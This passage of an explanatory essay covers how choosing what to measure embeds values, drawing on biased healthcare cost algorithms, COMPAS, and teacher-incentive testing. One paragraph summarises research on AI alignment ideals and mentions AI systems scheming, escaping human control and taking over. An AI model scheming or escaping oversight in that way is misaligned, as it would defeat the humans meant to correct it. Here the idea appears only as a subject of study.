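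The score did much worse at identifying who was ill. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport to a clinic or childcare during appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Because the algorithm predicted cost, it gave patients who didn't receive care lower scores than equally ill patients who did. Its makers had left race out of the inputs, but this didn't remove the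 bias, which came from using cost as the prediction target.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also built three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients that each algorithm scored highest.

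| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three identified both expensive patients and ill ones reasonably well, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom.

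### Which step would have caught it?

Stating the value first would have helped a little. The programme was partly meant to save money, which is why Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict costs reasonable. A hospital that had to write down its aims would have noticed that saving money and meeting health needs favoured different patients. But this wouldn't have been enough, because health needs were already the stated goal and the developers still predicted costs.

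Jacobs and Wallach write that a patient's care needs reflect their health, while their care costs reflect both their health and their access to care. Costs would therefore understate the needs of people who struggle to get care. Defining care needs carefully and comparing that definition with costs should have raised this suspicion before anyone looked at any data.

Comparing the measure with the construct would have caught the error. The industry had instead been comparing the measure with itself, which is like checking the spring test by seeing whether it predicts next year's spring test. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

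A careless comparison might still have missed the bias. Costs and illness are highly correlated, so a single overall correlation would have looked reassuring. A head count would have been more misleading, because Black patients were about 12 per cent of the sample and 18 per cent of those above the line, so the algorithm might have seemed to favour them. Jacobs and Wallach treat the 18 per cent as a warning sign, because Black Americans' poorer health should lead people to expect a larger share. They are right, but only someone already thinking about illness would see the warning. Comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score were did reveal the bias. To make that comparison, someone first had to care whether those patients were equally ill, so the evidence step depends on the value step.

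*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a statistical test for this kind of mistake. Someone names an outcome that the algorithm may predict and another that its scores must not be a proxy for. The test rescales the scores to fit each outcome and compares the algorithm's errors on the two. The algorithm passes only if its errors on the forbidden outcome are clearly larger. A failure is inconclusive, but it gives the developers reason to reconsider what they built the algorithm to predict. In a trial on university admissions, an algorithm passed when the forbidden outcome was gender and failed when it was race.

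In the health case, the result would depend on what someone thought to forbid. If the algorithm were allowed to predict cost but not race, it would probably pass, since it surely predicted high costs better than race. If it were allowed to predict illness but not cost, it would probably fail. The test is useful, but people have to know what they want the algorithm to predict before they can run it.

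Even if the score measured illness perfectly, that wouldn't justify using it to allocate places in the programme. The programme exists to help people, and health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. But a man with six illnesses, all under control, might gain less from a dedicated nurse than a woman with one uncontrolled illness. Obermeyer and colleagues recognise that working out who would benefit is a harder, causal question, and predicting illness instead of cost doesn't answer it. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that cost predictions can help insurers set prices and reserves, though they may be a poor basis for deciding who needs extra care.

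### What has happened since 2019

When Obermeyer and colleagues told the manufacturer what they had found, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

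The company's public statements were more defensive. According to Government Technology, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that its algorithm didn't discriminate or to stop using it. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true but didn't address the regulators' complaint, which was about how the model was used.

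Its subsidiary Optum made a better argument in a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. It called the researchers' conclusion misleading because the score was only one of several things meant to guide the choice of patients, and the doctor's expertise was supposed to matter most. But the study had data on the patients the hospital actually enrolled, and 19.2 per cent of them were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have made that 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9 per cent. So the doctors corrected little of the bias, if any.

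Regulation has partly followed. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* describes a 2024 federal rule that requires covered organisations to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use AI and similar tools to support care decisions. A court vacated some of the rule's provisions in October 2025, but the federal health department, HHS (2026), says the others remain in force. A ban on discrimination covers only some of the ways a measure can go wrong, since a score could be an equally poor measure of everyone's needs.

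In November 2026, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* reexamined the case using two simple models that differed only in whether they were trained to predict cost or illness. Predicting illness substantially reduced the gap. The models differed by about 0.47 chronic conditions, which is large when the average patient has 1.35.

### Arguments that more measuring can't settle

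Stating the value first also helps people notice when they disagree about it. In 2016, journalists reported that COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker answered that a high-risk score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

Both claims can be true at once. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. In each group, the system flags 80 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20 per cent of those who would not reoffend. In the second it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5 per cent of those who would not reoffend. Researchers have shown that a system like COMPAS can't satisfy both standards when the groups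 reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between the standards means choosing what fairness is. That is a dispute about values, and defendants can't easily take part when researchers conduct it in formulas.

In their position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find a similar confusion in AI research. They distinguish three ideals that researchers call "AI alignment". Some mean that a system reliably does what its developers want, others that it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society, and others that it won't pursue its own goals against human interests and escape human control.

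These ideals can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements should reduce the spread of misinformation. But people who fear an AI takeover might object, because the same training could make a scheming model more competent. Jha and colleagues leave it to future experiments to measure how often such conflicts arise.

Researchers who worry about AI takeover don't yet have a generally superhuman system to experiment on, so they measure something else in present models. They might ask whether a model has anything like preferences, and whether those preferences are desirable by some standard. Jha and colleagues want researchers to call this "preference alignment" and treat it as a proxy for the ideal. Critics could then dispute the experiment without disputing the ideal, and ask whether progress on the proxy makes takeover less likely.

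A new name would make it harder to report a better score as if it were a safer system, but it wouldn't be evidence that the proxy tracks the ideal. That evidence is especially hard to get for takeover, because no takeover has happened to compare the proxy with. Jha and colleagues also point out that disagreement about aims isn't always about values, which Weber's readers may overlook. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, but researchers who work on other problems mostly find it implausible, which is a disagreement about facts.

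### Values inside the measure

Counting illnesses instead of costs still involves a value judgement, even though this step was supposed to be about evidence. A count of chronic conditions gives high blood pressure and heart failure equal weight. Weighting conditions by pain or by the risk of death would rank the patients differently, and no blood test can show which weighting is right.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this is normal, because facts and values are often entangled. Calling a teacher cruel both describes her behaviour and condemns it. Putnam denied that anyone can split the word into a neutral description and a separate disapproval, because people can't tell what else counts as cruel unless they see what is bad about cruelty. "Poverty", "health" and "well-being" seem to be similar words. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a scientific claim "mixed" if it is about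 causes or correlations and defining at least one of its terms requires a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is a mixed claim, because a researcher can't test it without first deciding what counts as a life going well.

If Putnam and Alexandrova are right, there is no value-free measuring step for anyone to separate from the choice of a target.

Some philosophers conclude that, since such measures inevitably involve values, those values should come from stakeholders or the public. *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (Ohnesorge 2025) surveys these proposals. Alexandrova cites the UK's Office for National Statistics, which asked citizens in an online poll what mattered to them and used the answers to guide its choice of well-being measures. Alexandrova and Mark Fabian later had the staff and beneficiaries of a British charity help define well-being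 and choose the questions used to measure it. Andrew Schroeder would use the values of the whole public, because people may stop trusting science if scientists tailor their measures to particular groups.

Ohnesorge objects that all these proposals assume scientists could successfully quantify the same thing in several ways, one to suit each group's values, and that nobody has shown they can. For Ohnesorge, quantifying something requires numbers whose differences are meaningful, as they are for temperature, where 20 degrees is as far above 15 as 15 is above 10. Nobody has established this for well-being scores.

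Ohnesorge's evidence comes from the measurement of earthquakes. Seismologists first ranked earthquakes by intensity, meaning how strongly the ground shook in a given place and what effects the shaking had. The Rossi–Forel scale defined its ten levels by signs ranging from seismograph readings to "general panic". Citizens sent in reports, and maps of intensity helped show which areas were dangerous. The scale served the public very well. But there was no reason to think that the step from level III to level V was as large as the step from VII to IX, and different signs could put the same earthquake at different levels in the same place.

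In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale of magnitude:

M = log₁₀(A / A₀(d))

Here A is the largest swing that a seismograph records at distance d from the epicentre, and A₀(d) is the swing that a standard shock would produce at that distance. A swing ten times as large adds one to the magnitude. A later scale came closer to measuring the energy released at the fault. This scale passed the tests that intensity had failed, but seismologists had changed what they were measuring. Each earthquake now had one number, which described the fault rather than the shaking at any particular place. That number was of little use for mapping danger, and seismologists had to revive intensity scales in this century to make progress on such maps.

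Ohnesorge argues that people must often choose between quantifying and matching their measures to stakeholders' values. Ohnesorge would rather keep quantifying and make it legitimate in some other way, but leaves open how to do that.

One case is weak support for "often", and many public measures don't need equal intervals anyway. A government can count the people below a poverty line without claiming that poverty has units like degrees. The earthquake example also shows why it is useful to keep measures and aims separate. Seismologists can use magnitude to study the Earth and intensity to advise a city on which buildings to reinforce. It would be a mistake to plan the city around magnitude because it is the better measurement.

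### Different reasons for different steps

Defenders of the separation can reply that the definition, the measurement and the target need only serve different purposes and rest on different reasons, and that the measure need not be value-free. Jacobs and Wallach, for example, say explicitly that values play a part throughout measurement.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended the stronger position that a physiologist can call an animal anaemic, and so judge it against a standard of healthy blood, without endorsing that standard. Ohnesorge reports that few philosophers are now satisfied with this position, since someone has to choose the standard and the choice can affect people's lives. Those who give the weaker reply accept this objection and hold that whoever chooses the standard should defend it openly as a value judgement.

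Suppose a government counts anyone living on less than £200 a week as poor, and finds a million such people. The £200 line reflects a value judgement about what a decent life requires. A statistician who thinks the line should be £250 can still discover that the survey missed 100,000 people below £200, and the ministers who chose the line would have to accept the correction. So the count can be factually right or wrong, even though values went into the definition.

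Suppose the government sets a target of halving the million. The cheapest way to start is to give £5 a week to everyone who has £195, and nothing to people who have £80. The people who drew the line because they cared about the poor would object. The measure reflects their value judgement, but that judgement doesn't show that the government ought to lower the number by the cheapest means. The target still needs its own argument, so the reply works.

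Putnam may not have disagreed with defining the target separately from the measure. He attacked the idea of an absolute gulf between facts and values, but allowed that people can usefully distinguish them in some contexts, which is all this separation requires.

Even on this reply, the is–ought gap is narrower for a word like "poverty" than it was for the figure on the superintendent's index card. The fact that a million people are poor is already a reason to help them, whereas "the average is 62" gives nobody a reason to do anything. We still have to argue about how to help and at what cost.

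The reply also implies that a board can't settle the values at the start and leave the rest to neutral experts. Specialists make value judgements when they decide how to count illnesses or how large a gap between Black and white patients is tolerable. The question of who decides therefore comes up again at the later steps, and the answer shouldn't always be whoever holds the data.

Finally, people can accept the evidence for a measure and still reject it. Suppose a mother whose family speaks Bengali at home complains that the spring test counts only reading in English. She could accept that the scores match the specialists' judgements almost perfectly and still object to how the district defined reading. The board chose that definition, so the board should answer her.

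## Using one test to measure and another to set incentives

Suppose the board responds to the Bengali-speaking mother by offering the test in both languages, and everyone now accepts the district's definition of reading. The district still uses one spring test for two purposes. It compares the average with last year's to see whether pupils are improving, and it pays bonuses to schools whose scores rise. In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, Neal (2013) argues that a test designed for comparing years will fail at both purposes once bonuses depend on it, and that education authorities need two tests.

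### Why yearly comparisons make a test predictable

If the average rises from 62 to 65 and every question this year is new, the scores alone can't show whether the pupils read better or the questions were easier.

To tell them apart, testers need to know how hard at least some of the questions are, so other pupils have to answer those questions first. Testers either repeat some of last year's questions or try out new ones on a sample of pupils. According to Neal, a fifth or more of the questions on many modern tests come from the year before. A fifth of the spring test would be 8 of its 40 questions. If last year's pupils got 60 per cent of those eight right and this year's get 65 per cent, the district has some evidence of better reading, because the eight questions haven't changed.

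The eight questions should also resemble the other 32, or they would be a poor basis for judging the whole test. So a teacher with a copy of last year's paper has eight of this year's questions and a good idea of what the rest will look like.

Keeping the old papers secret wouldn't be enough, because new tests tend to resemble old ones. Most large tests rely on item response theory, which uses statistical models to estimate each pupil's achievement and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. The models assume that if Suzy's achievement is higher than Joe's, she is more likely than Joe to get any given question right. Test developers try out their questions and tend to keep those that fit this assumption. When a style of question fits, they have good reason to write more like it. They also give question writers detailed guidelines so that each year's test covers the curriculum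 in the same way.

Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, gives an extreme example of this from New York. The state wanted its eighth-graders (aged about 13) to apply percentages to problems such as tax, interest, commission and tips. Over five years it asked 12 questions about this. Eleven gave an amount and a percentage, and pupils had to find either that percentage of the amount or the new total after adding or subtracting it. A pupil who had learned to look for key words such as "total" could get most of these right with little idea of what a percentage is.

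Once pay or jobs depend on scores, such patterns make coaching worthwhile. Teachers spend lessons on test-taking tricks, so the bonuses encourage worse teaching. Scores also rise faster than learning, so the district can no longer trust comparisons with last year's scores.

Koretz explains how coaching can distort results even on the repeated questions. Suppose teachers drill pupils on questions like the eight repeated ones, and pupils now get 70 per cent of the eight right instead of 60 without reading any better. The testers assume that the eight are as hard as before, so they conclude that the pupils have improved and report a gain for the whole district. They check whether any repeated question has become easier relative to the others, but none stands out if all eight have become easier together.

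### Hidden action

The district could avoid the problem if it could watch every lesson and pay for the good ones. To explain why it can't simply pay for scores instead, Neal draws on a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about hidden action, meaning work that an employer can't observe. An employer who pays for a measured result should expect trouble if employees can easily raise it in ways that contribute little to what the employer wants. Neal presents Campbell's law as a case of this in a 2013 World Bank talk, *Information Economics and Education Policy*.

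The damage depends partly on whether the hidden action replaces useful work or is done in addition to it. If teachers coached their pupils only on Saturdays, weekday lessons could go on as before. But school hours are roughly fixed, so an hour of coaching usually means one less hour of teaching.

Coaching matters less when a test is used only to select people. Applicants to American graduate schools spend time and money learning tricks for the Graduate Record Exam. If able applicants learn the tricks as easily as less able ones, the exam still ranks everyone correctly, and each applicant prepares only once. By contrast, teachers whose rewards depend on scores have a reason to replace lessons with coaching every year.

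Neal's most striking evidence comes from an exam of this selective kind, which American accountants take to qualify. Between 2005 and 2010 the pass rate on its regulation paper rose from just over 40 per cent to over 50 per cent. In 2011 the examiners changed the format but made no significant change to the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth before partly recovering the following year. College accounting classes are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that quickly, so Neal concludes that preparation companies had learned the old format and had to start again. Some well-prepared candidates may also have hurried to take the exam before it changed, which would exaggerate the drop. Even so, candidates seem to have been learning something that was useful only while the format stayed the same.

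Coaching occurred for this exam even though it had simulations and written answers as well as multiple-choice questions, so a more sophisticated test may not end coaching.

### A tracking test and a bonus test

Neal would have the district keep a conventional tracking test, with repeated questions and a stable format, and attach no rewards or penalties to it. A separate bonus test would determine teachers' rewards. It would have new questions every year, in formats teachers couldn't predict, so their best strategy would be to teach the subject.

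Neal argues that the bonus test only needs to rank pupils who take it at the same time, so it doesn't matter that the test can't show whether this year's pupils read better than last year's. Many university lecturers already work this way. They set a new exam each year, because students collect the old ones, and grade on a curve.

Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, turn this idea into a pay scheme:

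1. Group each pupil with others who began the year at the same level, in similar classes.
2. Give everyone the bonus test at the end of the year.
3. Work out what share of the group each pupil matched or beat.
4. Add up these shares for all of a teacher's pupils, and pay a bonus in proportion to the total.

A weak reader who finishes ahead of 70 per cent of the pupils who started level with him adds 0.7 to his teacher's total, while a strong reader who beats only 40 per cent of her group adds 0.4, even if her score is far higher. So the teacher can't raise her bonus by neglecting weak readers in favour of children who were already doing well.

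To show why ranks can be enough, Barlevy and Neal write a pupil's skill at the end of the year as

a′ = g(a) + t + αe + ε

Here g(a) is the level the pupil would have reached anyway from a starting level of a, t is the teacher's effort with the whole class, e is her effort in tutoring this pupil, α is how productive the tutoring is, and ε is luck. If two pupils start at the same level, g(a) is the same for both, so which of them finishes ahead depends only on their teachers' efforts and on luck.

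Suppose that, when teachers are trying equally hard, one extra unit of skill raises a pupil's chance of beating a matched pupil by 2 percentage points, and that this unit is worth $10 to society. If the district pays a teacher $500 each time her pupil beats a matched pupil, an extra unit of skill earns her 0.02 × $500 = $10 on average. She therefore has a reason to put in more effort as long as she would do it for less than it is worth to society. Tutoring raises her expected bonus for one pupil, while better class teaching raises it for all of them, so the bonus also encourages the right balance between the two.

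This calculation doesn't depend on the test's scale. If the testers doubled every score, or stretched the top half of the scale, the same pupils would still be ahead. Officials therefore can't make teachers look better by adjusting how they convert marks into scores, which removes the temptation to try.

Two field experiments have tried paying teachers this way. *Pay by Design* describes one in western China, where teachers were randomly assigned to compete for rewards on one of three measures. Teachers paid by percentile got better results than those paid for their class's average score at the end of the year or for its average gain. In Tanzania, *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) compared the percentile scheme with simpler payments for pupils who reached set levels of proficiency. In theory, proficiency payments encourage teachers to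 concentrate on certain pupils, but both schemes raised scores among pupils at every starting level. Both experiments compared ways of turning scores into pay, so they are much better evidence about the bonus formula than about whether unpredictable questions prevent coaching.

### Kentucky's two sets of scores

The United States has had something like a tracking test for decades. The National Assessment of Educational Progress tests a sample of pupils in each state in reading and maths, usually every two years, and the results carry no rewards or penalties for schools. Researchers can therefore compare a state's scores on its own high-stakes test with its scores on the national one.

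The best-known comparison comes from Kentucky. Education Week reported in 1995 that the state had replaced its whole school system under a 1990 law and moved away from multiple choice towards essays, practical tasks and collections of classwork. The state rewarded schools whose scores rose and penalised others. In the first two years, fourth-grade reading scores (for children of about nine) rose by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but did not rise on the national one. On the reading district's test, where a standard deviation is 10 points, this would be like a rise from 62 to 69.5 that disappears when children take a different test.

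Koretz cites a 1995 review for those figures. Koretz and Barron then examined the gains over a longer period in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). After three years, maths scores in the fourth and eighth grades had risen about four times as much on the state test as on the national one.

Kentucky's teachers had a similar impression. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), they attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

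Kentucky's children may still have learned to read better. Education Week reported in 1999 that the state's fourth-grade reading scores on the national test rose between 1994 and 1998. Critics suspected that leaving out pupils with disabilities had inflated the result, but a reviewer found the rise "clearly significant" even in the worst case. The reforms may have taken longer to work than the state test scores suggested. Texas also had a mixture of real and doubtful gains. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, by Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, found that the state's fourth-graders improved more in maths on the national test than pupils elsewhere, but less than they did on the state's own test.

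### Comparisons across all the states

Kentucky is an extreme case. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) uses data from across the country. It covers every two-year period between 2009 and 2024 in which a state kept its own test comparable and the necessary data existed, excluding 2019 to 2022 because of the pandemic. This gives 628 pairs of trends, each comparing one state's two tests in the same subject and grade.

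On average, the state trend was higher than the national trend by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, or half a point on the reading district's test. That difference is small, but since 2015 the average state trend has been a rise of 0.041, while the average national trend has been a fall of 0.008. Someone who saw only the states' own results would think children were slowly getting better at reading and maths.

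A constant excess of 0.05 would be easy to subtract, so it matters more whether the states that improve fastest on their own tests also improve fastest on the national one. Reardon and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.47 between the true trends across all years. For the years since 2015 they estimate 0.61, but the same data could also support 0.87.

The estimate varies because nobody knows how much of the variation between state trends is error. The formula for the correlation is

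r = C / √(V₁V₂)

where C is the covariance, which measures how far the two true trends move together, and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the true trends on the national and the state tests. Since 2015, C is 0.00168 and V₁ is 0.00101. States test nearly every pupil, so their trends contain very little sampling error. If they contain no other error, V₂ is 0.00746 and r is 0.61.

But the repeated questions probably add another error. If the testers had repeated a different set of eight, they would have got a slightly different trend, however many pupils took the test. States don't seem to publish the size of this error. The larger it is, the less of the variation between state trends is real, so V₂ shrinks. C hardly changes, because random errors in the state tests don't make them move with the national test. The correlation therefore goes up.

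| Assumed extra error variance in state trends | Reliability of state trends | Correlation of true trends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 0.002 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.004 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The assumption in the bottom row is at the upper end of what Reardon and colleagues consider plausible. Under it, the two tests mostly show the same states improving. Under the assumption in the top row, the state tests reflect a good deal that the national test doesn't. The average excess is about 0.05 in every row.

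### Coaching, content or security?

The excess could have an innocent cause. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* points out that pupils should improve more on a test that follows their state's curriculum than on a general one. If a state teaches and tests more geometry, its scores should rise faster on its own test, even without coaching.

This objection is hard to dismiss in general, and Reardon and colleagues don't claim to know what causes the 0.05. It is much weaker for Kentucky, where the legislature had required the state test to follow the national test's framework. A difference in content could still explain part of the gap, but it could hardly explain a gain of three-quarters of a standard deviation on one test and none on the other. Sampling error can't explain it either. The typical error in a state's two-year national trend is now about 0.05, and it would have had to be many times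 larger in the 1990s to produce this gap.

In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a hostile 2017 review of a book by Koretz, Phelps accepts that inflated scores are common but blames lax security instead of high stakes. In the 1980s a doctor named John Cannell noticed that every American state using nationally normed tests claimed to be above average. Phelps says almost none of those tests had any stakes. Schools kept reusing papers, teachers could study them beforehand, and administrators liked to report good news. Phelps contrasts this with Chile's university entrance exam, which has high stakes but is run by 25,000 outside supervisors. Schools never see the exam in advance, and all the questions change every year. Phelps reports no sign of inflation there.

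Phelps is right that a test without official stakes isn't automatically safe. In an early experiment, Koretz found that third-grade maths scores were inflated by half a school year in a district that imposed no tangible penalties but where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores. So besides carrying no bonuses, a tracking test needs outside supervisors and protection from informal pressure.

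But the Chilean exam is a poor argument against Neal, because an exam that changes completely every year is close to what he wants for the bonus test. Security also protects only the questions themselves. The New York teachers could learn how the state asked about percentages without seeing the exam in advance, because the state published its questions after using them.

Phelps also rejects the premise that tests only sample a subject. As a test developer, Phelps made sure that every item in the official curriculum had at least one question. That is good practice, but not everyone follows it. A study Koretz cites found that New York's eighth-grade maths tests covered only 58 per cent of the state's standards over three years. Even a test with one question on every standard samples only some of the ways to ask about each one. The percentage questions, for example, all came from a single standard.

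### The price of a second test

Keeping the stakes off a test can make it less accurate in other ways, because pupils may not try. If their effort is the same every year, the trend will still be about right, but if they try less over time, scores will fall even though nobody has learned less. Koretz also raises the problem of motivation for the bonus test, which matters to teachers but not to the children who take it. A well-liked teacher might get a class to try harder on the day without having taught it any better.

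The national test is also noisy, because it reaches only about 1,750 pupils for each state, subject and grade. Reardon and colleagues put the reliability of its two-year trends, meaning the share of the variation between states that reflects real differences in progress, at 0.49 overall and 0.38 since 2015. A typical error for one state is 0.046, almost as large as the average excess in the state trends. Because errors cancel over hundreds of comparisons, the national test can show that state tests overstate progress on average, but not whether a particular state's small gain last year was genuine. A district that hopes to stop raising scores when real learning begins to fall would usually need a more precise test.

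The district could get a more precise measure by testing more children, but it can also recover some precision by combining the tests. The trend on a state's own test is precise but measures something slightly different from the national test, so Reardon and colleagues correct it using the past relationship between the two. Since 2015, each extra 0.10 on a state's own test has gone with about 0.02 on the national one. Suppose a state's own scores rise by 0.141, which is 0.10 more than average. The estimate for the national test is then the average change of −0.008 plus about 0.022, or a rise of roughly 0.014. The typical error of such estimates is 0.025, a little over half that of the national test itself, and combining the estimate with the national result reduces it to 0.022.

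This correction works only because someone keeps giving the national test. Without it, nobody would know that a gain of 0.141 should shrink to 0.014. The relationship can also change over time. The average excess was almost zero between 2011 and 2013 but 0.085 between 2013 and 2015, although the second figure rests on only 26 pairs of trends.

Koretz calls Neal's design intriguing but sees several practical problems. Testing time would roughly double, which parents and teachers might not accept. The two tests would have to cover similar material, since it would be odd to judge teachers on one thing and pupils on another, but the more alike the tests are, the less protection separating them provides. The ranking of pupils might also change a lot from one unfamiliar format to the next. Neal replies to this last worry that a teacher's bonus depends on a whole class, so errors about individual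 pupils matter less. That helps with random errors, but not if a new format suits everything one teacher has taught.

Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed keeping one test and hiding some unusual questions in it. New York, for example, could have included a few questions that gave the old and new prices and asked for the percentage change, then compared pupils' results on these with their results on the usual questions. Pupils who did well only on the usual questions would probably have been coached. In early trials this approach detected some score inflation. But a few extra questions measure it imprecisely, and testers may need two or three years to notice which patterns teachers are exploiting.

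School systems have shown little interest in either idea. In a 2020 blog post quoted by Nonpartisan Education Review, Koretz wrote that such proposals had prompted little further research and "have not affected practice". Unpredictable tests can provoke intense protests from parents and teachers. Neal admitted in the World Bank talk that nobody yet knew how to design a measure that would make good teaching the best way to score well.

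### What the two tests leave open

Barlevy and Neal acknowledge that their scheme does not address outright cheating, and that the curriculum the tests cover may never include qualities such as curiosity and creativity. They see the scheme as one part of a wider system for managing teachers.

The scheme also depends on someone deciding what counts as skill and what it is worth. The $10 in the example was an assumption that no test result could have supplied. If the board had chosen to teach speed without understanding, Barlevy and Neal's formula would have encouraged teachers to put the right amount of effort into that goal, and the tracking test would have accurately measured progress towards it, even though the goal was bad.

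The same choice comes up in Koretz's comparison of test questions about the volume of boxes in Massachusetts and Singapore. Until 2011, Massachusetts gave its tenth-graders the formula and usually asked about a completely full box, so they only had to multiply. Singapore's sixth-graders have to know the formula and use it to compare partly filled boxes of different sizes. A state could use either kind of question in its tracking test and its bonus test, keep coaching out of both, and rank every pupil correctly. It would still have to decide whether sixteen-year-olds ought to be able to work out the volume of water in a partly filled box.
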